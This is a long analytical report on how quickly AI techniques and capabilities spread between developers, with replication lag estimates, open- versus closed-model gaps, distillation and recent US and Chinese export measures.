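Cottier distinguished four ways in which a model or method spreads:

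- **Open publication:** the developer makes it public.
- **Replication:** another developer trains the same architecture from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's scores.
- **Incremental research:** a developer makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- **Multiple discovery:** two developers reach the same result independently.

Before OPT-175B, developers built their GPT-3-like models through incremental research. A company that can afford to build such a model has little reason to copy GPT-3 exactly when it could try to beat it. This helps explain why a model better than GPT-3 existed 16 months before an equal one that others could download.

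The seven-month lag for Gopher also depends on inside information. DeepMind did not publish its paper until December 2021, so an outsider would have measured 19 months. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner.

In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Developers can now download a strong base model and skip pretraining, which makes post-training techniques easier to copy. But Cottier also expected the leading laboratories to publish less, and o1 fits that prediction. Compute is still a barrier to large new pretraining runs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

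### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. On 20 November, 69 days later, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online and claimed that it matched o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released first, on two mathematics benchmarks. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement.

The 69-day gap somewhat understates how far DeepSeek was behind OpenAI. In a forum post titled *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one user found DeepSeek's preview as good as o1-preview at school competition mathematics but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. The post also notes that the full o1 was much stronger than o1-preview. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI opened applications to test o1's successor, o3, on 20 December, before R1 came out.

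Many other teams tried to match o1. *o1-Coder* (2024) lists nine research and hobby projects and six industrial releases by December 2024, including Alibaba's QwQ. Some of these teams pursued ideas that R1 later showed to be unnecessary. The first part of *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) covers less than four weeks of work, in which a university group trained a model on 327 examples of long reasoning that included mistakes and corrections. The group produced such examples with a tree search, which explores many partial solutions.

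In the second part of the project, the same group (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) took a shortcut. They asked o1 to solve hard problems and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of its answers. By 22 November, their model could solve 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. They had matched o1-preview's result without learning how OpenAI achieved it. They warned that other teams were using this shortcut without disclosing it, which means that some claimed replications of o1 may not be evidence about its method.

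The fastest replication may have been private. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1-style reasoning within about two weeks. If this is true, most of the delay before public replications came from training and release rather than from working out the method.

### AlphaFold 2's near-reproduction

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. After it won an international contest in late 2020, outsiders knew the general components of its architecture but not the details or the training methods. DeepMind published the details and training methods on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a similar system it had built from the general outline alone.

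RoseTTAFold's predicted shapes for the contest's proteins scored 80.3% for how closely they matched the real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute. An academic team could therefore get enough compute for a full attempt, which almost none could do for GPT-3. But the ten-point gap is large, and closing it without DeepMind's paper might have taken much longer than seven months.

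### How quickly companies copied older technology

The economist Edwin Mansfield studied the same question in other industries in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked usually leaked out within about a year.

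Copying takes further work, and Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study that measured how much for 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, the imitator needed about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its costs. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than 100% of it. Some innovators had practical know-how that no patent disclosed, which made their products as expensive to copy as to invent.

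Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, analysed companies' answers to similar questions in a 2014 survey in Flanders, Belgium. On average, important research decisions took 14.9 months to leak, and imitation followed 19.0 months after a product reached the market. These averages are uncertain because companies found the timing questions hard and fewer than a hundred answered each one. A more useful result for forecasting is that only 46% of 423 companies reported that anyone had imitated their products or processes in the previous ten years.

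AI developers seem to copy each other faster than this, because they don't need to build a factory and anyone can test a competitor's model on the day it comes out. The older studies are still a useful guide to what happens when a company reveals nothing.

### Estimating the delay in four steps

Competitors have to learn of an idea, reconstruct the method, train a model with it and release the model. The total delay is therefore

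delay = learning + reconstruction + training + release.

Suppose a closed laboratory releases a model that is much better at some task and says little about the new post-training method behind it. The forecast is of when another developer will first release an open-weight model that comes close to the same results. The table gives three values for each step, in months.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Evidence |
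|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the idea | 0 | 1 | 12 | OpenAI's announcement named reinforcement learning; Mansfield's firms kept details secret for about a year |
| Reconstructing the method | 1 | 3 | 9 | R1-Lite-Preview took ten weeks including training; RoseTTAFold took about seven months |
| Training | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | R1-Zero took just over a week; Epoch AI suggests three months for a new run |
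| Release | 0 | 2 | 4 | DeepSeek took two months from preview to weights; Cottier puts the delay to GPT-3's paper at four |

The middle values are judgements between the extremes, and the nine months for reconstruction are a guess that allows for false starts.

The low values add up to a month and a half and the high ones to 28 months, but the steps are unlikely to all go well or all go badly. A simple alternative is to give each low and each high value a probability of 25% and each middle value 50%, and to treat the steps as independent. Across the 81 possible combinations, this gives about a 50% chance that the total is nine months or less, a 10% chance that it is about four and a half months or less, and a 90% chance that it is 20 months or less. The median forecast is longer than the seven months the middle values add up to because a step can overrun by much more than it can save.

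R1 came four months after o1, which would be near the fast end of this range. That seems right, since OpenAI had revealed the most important idea and DeepSeek already had GRPO. OPT-175B came 23 months after GPT-3, which would be beyond its slow end. For a technique that requires training only a few companies can afford, GPT-3 is a better comparison than o1, and the forecast should allow much more time for the training step.

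In the second example, a developer publishes a new architecture with its code and weights, and the forecast is of when another developer will first use it in a flagship model.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to trust the idea | 0 | 1 | 7 | MLA was public for seven months before DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reproducing and testing it | 1 | 2 | 4 | Moonshot's Moonlight came two months after V3 |
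| Waiting for a new model and training it | 2 | 4 | 12 | V3's pretraining took almost two months; Moonshot's new designs came a year apart |
| Release | 0 | 1 | 2 | DeepSeek took two months from preview to weights |

The same calculation gives a middle estimate of nine months, with 80% of the combinations between about five and 17 months. When a technique is published, the developer can skip most of the reconstruction but then has to wait for its next pretraining run.

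In the earlier comparison, the five techniques other than reasoning training reached flagship use five to 15 months after publication, with a median of nine. Their agreement with the values in the table supports the method only weakly, because several of those values come from the same techniques.

### The chance that nobody copies it

Both estimates assume that someone eventually copies the technique. The chance that nobody ever does needs a separate number, because averaging it into the delay would make little sense: no number of months stands for "never". If p is that chance and F(t) is the share of eventual copies that arrive by month t, then

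chance of a copy by month t = (1 − p) · F(t).

The assumed value of p for the unpublished method is 15%, because competitors can see that the method produces a large gain and there may be several ways to achieve it. For the architecture, the assumed value is 40%, which is between two figures from the older studies: 14 of Mansfield's 48 products (29%) had no imitator yet, and 54% of the Flemish companies reported none. The 40% applies to an architecture that already works in a leading model. Most changes that developers describe in technical reports would need a much higher figure.

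| Months | Unpublished method, if anyone copies it | Allowing for "never" | Published architecture, if anyone adopts it | Allowing for "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 22% | 18% | 11% |
| 9 | 54% | 46% | 51% | 30% |
| 12 | 63% | 53% | 61% | 37% |
| 24 | 98% | 83% | Almost 100% | 60% |

A copy of the unpublished method becomes more likely than not after 11 months instead of nine, and a copy of the architecture after 16 months instead of nine. If p were above 50%, a copy would never become more likely than not, however quickly the eventual adopters moved.

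### Errors that make the forecast too early or too late

Most of the known problems make these forecasts predict replication too early. The most serious is that the lags people write about tend to come from famous successes. GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 all impressed competitors enough that they raced to replicate them, and someone got close each time. A secret technique that nobody managed to copy would leave no lag to measure, and outsiders might not know it existed.

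Generous definitions of success also shorten the measured lag. Counting R1-Lite-Preview as a copy of o1 halves the lag, although it matched only the weaker preview version of o1, and only in some subjects. If the forecast is about replicating the method, counting models trained on o1's answers also makes the lag look too short. A lag measured from an announcement leaves out any work the competitor had already done, so a technique that took everyone by surprise would probably take longer to replicate.

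The first adoption also tends to come later when fewer developers are capable of it. In the earlier example with 16 equally quick developers, it came after just under two months on average. With only four, it would take more than five months. DeepSeek played an unusually large part in these cases, since it published MLA and released the first open-weight model comparable to o1. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, or the compute gap left fewer open developers able to follow the leaders, forecasts based on past lags would be too short.

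The cases also depend on each other. R1-Lite-Preview and R1 came from one project, and many attempts to match o1 used the same Qwen base models and published ideas. Fifteen such attempts therefore provide far less information than 15 independent observations would. This makes the true range wider than the calculated one, but it doesn't make the forecast too early or too late. The same is true if the steps are linked, for example because a method that is hard to guess is also hard to get working.

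If AI systems do more of the engineering, replication would instead come sooner than past lags suggest. Reconstruction and testing should speed up most, because that step is largely writing code and running experiments. Halving the time assumed for it lowers the middle estimate from nine months to seven for the unpublished method, and from nine to eight for the architecture. The effect is modest because the other steps take as long as before, and a training run still takes weeks. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the speed-up from AI was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It also pointed out that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so imitators may gain less than the companies they are trying to copy.

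## How much lead time does a technique give its developer?

A developer that invents a technique may have about nine months before a competitor uses it in a leading model. Its lead in overall model quality can differ, because matching a whole model also takes chips, data and sometimes the outputs of a stronger model, and a competitor can often reach the same results in another way. In 2026 the best open-weight models have matched closed models released about four months earlier on a general index, and four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks.

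### Technique lags and capability lags

A capability lag is the time between the first closed model to reach some level of performance and the first open-weight model to match it. It can be shorter than the adoption lag of any technique inside the closed model. Huang and colleagues, for example, matched o1-preview in mathematics using only o1's answers, without needing its method. A capability lag can also be much longer than the time needed to understand a method. EleutherAI had a full description of GPT-3 but had not reproduced the model by 2022.

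### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures the general gap between open and closed models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber tasks and published its first comparison of the two groups in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results from a cyber version of the ECI and from a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

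| Measure | Source | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index | Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 3 on average |
| General index | Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Cyber tasks | AISI, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Cyber tasks | AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Cyber index | Epoch AI, October 2026, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

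The four-month gap on the general index corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put the earlier gap at about 7 points, so the gap has grown only slightly. On cyber tasks, AISI found that open models had caught up somewhat since 2025. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's latest range, but the two organisations use different tests, so this is not good evidence that the gap has widened again.

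One way to calculate such a lag comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. For an open model released on date D with score S, the lag is

D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4 months describe the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched. Nobody could know in June how long an open model would take to match Fable 5, so that lag was censored, like the lags of developers that have not yet adopted DSA.

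The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The same correction would raise Epoch AI's four-month gap to nearly eight months, but it may not apply to an index that combines many benchmarks. Tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can make a model look worse than it is.

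Open models seem to be closest to closed ones in programming. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. Lambert, in Interconnects, also expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the answers. But he suspects that general indexes make open models look closer than they are, because the best closed models keep becoming useful for new tasks.

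### Whether better methods can make up for less compute

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a developer with a tenth of its competitors' compute probably can't make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying them, or training on a competitor's outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both adopt a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result, the gap is still tenfold. If only the smaller developer has the technique, the gap falls to fivefold, and closing it completely would take between three and four such exclusive techniques in total.

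DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO are evidence that a developer short of compute can invent good methods. Such a developer also has more reason to try risky designs, because a larger developer loses more when a run fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Larger companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI adds that many of the most important advances, including modern transformer language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. This is only partial evidence that more compute helps developers invent better methods, because these companies also had more researchers.

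Copying avoids some of the research costs. But a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. Larger companies can also copy smaller ones. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't replaced their own research.

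### Training on a competitor's outputs

In the third approach, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, often including the reasoning that led to them. Developers usually call this distillation, though Epoch AI considers the term inaccurate. It helps smaller developers most, because only they have a much stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives these models' scores on the AIME and MATH mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

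| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's mathematical ability, while the smallest model lost almost two-thirds of its AIME score. The MATH column probably overstates the method's success, since Wu and colleagues found signs that a Qwen2.5 model had memorised many of the problems. Science scores fell sooner as the models got smaller, which suggests that imitation transfers a way of reasoning more easily than broad knowledge.

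Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold. In one of its examples, OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the OLMo 3 recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. A developer that distils still needs its own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

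In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that hid who was sending the queries. The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development.

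The advisory's lists of models call for some caution. Its list for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1, so GPT-5 could only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. American companies have also trained on each other's outputs. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026), Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs.

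### Fast followers and Kimi K3

DeepSeek matched o1 within months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026. Epoch AI's conclusion has to be consistent with both facts, though they seem to count against it.

Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's success convinces others that a result is possible, so they put more effort into achieving it. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. A new kind of training can therefore make up for a large difference in compute while even the leaders have yet to scale it up, but this advantage doesn't last unless more breakthroughs follow. OpenAI had already announced o3 when R1 came out.

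K3 is a harder case because no single breakthrough explains it. Moonshot combined its own linear attention with NVIDIA's LatentMoE in a very large model. The American agencies also allege that Moonshot trained K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. If so, the data probably influenced only the last stages of training, because Fable 5 was on Artificial Analysis's index by 17 June, about six weeks before K3's release, and a model of K3's size takes longer than that to pretrain.

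A rough calculation indicates how much help a developer would need to be only four months behind with a tenth of the compute. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a developer with a tenth of their compute and the same methods is behind by

1 / log₁₀ G years.

If G is 10, the expected lag is 12 months. A lag of four months would mean an effective gap of only 10^(4/12), or about 2.2, so the smaller developer must have gained a factor of about 4.6 that its competitors did not. This is within the "several-fold" saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation. But 10 is an invented value for G, and if G were 30, the expected lag would be about eight months. The compute gap may also be smaller for individual training runs than for whole budgets. K3 is therefore compatible with Epoch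 AI's argument if Moonshot had some advantage beyond copying published techniques.

### What closed developers gain from open ones

A closed developer can read DeepSeek's reports and adopt what works without publishing anything itself. Outsiders can't inspect its configuration files, so they can't measure how quickly it adopts new techniques. OpenAI's gpt-oss used YaRN, which at least suggests that OpenAI's researchers follow open work.

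A developer that publishes a technique loses most of the lead it gave them over the largest companies, because those companies have the chips to test it quickly. They can also combine it with their own unpublished methods. The exchange is more equal among open developers. Moonshot copied DeepSeek's MLA, and DeepSeek later used Muon, which Moonshot had shown to work in a trillion-parameter model.

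### How long safeguards have

For a government or company preparing for new cyberattacks, the capability lag matters more than the lag of any technique. A closed developer can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but once the weights of an equally capable model are public, nobody controls access. AISI warns that users can easily bypass such a model's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer can't recall the model either.

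AISI's range for the lag, four to seven months, is wide enough to make a large practical difference. Suppose hospitals need six months to repair the weaknesses that a new closed model can exploit. They finish a month before open models catch up if the lag is seven months, but two months after if it is four. They should plan for four, because attackers need only one capable open model. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that financial regulators were already asking about such risks in June 2026, when an AISI official put the lag at five to seven months.

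A closed developer can extend the lead time by giving defenders early access. Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to participants in Project Glasswing. Limiting access also prevents competitors from training on the model's outputs.

### What secrecy or delay would gain

The case for secrecy is that competitors have to reconstruct the method, which might take them about three months by the middle value of the earlier forecast, or six by Cottier's guess for GPT-3. If a capability is dangerous, a few extra months could double the time available to prepare defences. A developer could gain more time by also hiding the result, as DeepMind did when it kept Gopher unpublished for a year, but it could not then sell the model.

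Keeping a technique secret gains a developer less time when others discover it independently. DeepSeek kept its Keep Routing step unpublished for nine months, but Alibaba described a similar step about four months into that period. Open developers can hide an architecture only until they release the weights. Moonshot released the weights for K3.1 Pro about three weeks after it began selling access to the model.

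Secrecy also has drawbacks. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust and users around the world, although they gave up revenue for it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models are safer because many people can examine them. Hiding a training method also prevents outsiders from checking whether the method introduces new risks.

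Protecting outputs may give a developer more lead time than protecting methods, at least against developers that rely on distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced defences in October that it claims cut the reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic admits that the defences cost it revenue and may disrupt legitimate users. They also work only if other companies do the same, since a developer blocked by Anthropic can turn to another company's model.

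### American measures on outputs and chips

The American agencies' September advisory similarly recommends that AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. According to Zhou, the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, as of mid-October. Bills in Congress would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models, and the Senate's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's ban to models substantially derived from them. These proposals would shrink the market for Chinese models but would not directly slow their development.

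A chip rule of 16 November bears more directly on the compute gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department now requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips provide. The limit applies across linked data centres, but the rule does not cover recommendation systems for shops and social media.

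DeepSeek could repeat V3's pretraining on 750 such chips in about five months. The largest Chinese training runs, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about two years on the same number of chips running at 40% of peak speed. If the rule works, it should slow large pretraining runs much more than post-training. Chinese developers can still use chips at home, so the rule's effect on capability lags will depend on how much of their computing they now rent abroad.

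### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that China bans or restricts. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad or license the technology for foreign use.

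ChinaTalk reports that the draft covers large models that meet any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or usage. Exporters would need a licence for the weights and for unpublished architecture designs and training methods. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold, but Kimi K3 and three models from Alibaba and Baidu exceed the parameter threshold. More will probably follow, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

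The draft would not necessarily end open releases. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that developers would get automatic licences to open-source their technology (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). The controls would cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but not selling access over the internet. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the list was still a draft on 17 November, but registration was already compulsory. Moonshot nevertheless released the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model well above the size threshold, that month.

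If the ministry grants licences as quickly as it promises, adoption lags should hardly change. They may even shorten at first, because public technology is exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. A stricter policy would have large effects, because Chinese laboratories supply nearly all current open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

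Eight of the 16 large-model developers on the earlier list are Chinese. In the earlier example of equally quick developers, the average wait for a first adoption would rise from just under two months to about three if all eight stopped releasing weights. Losing DeepSeek's publications would probably matter more, because other developers would have fewer new techniques to adopt. Chinese developers could still use each other's methods through private exchanges or staff who change employers, but outsiders would no longer have the configuration files and reports needed to measure how quickly they did so.
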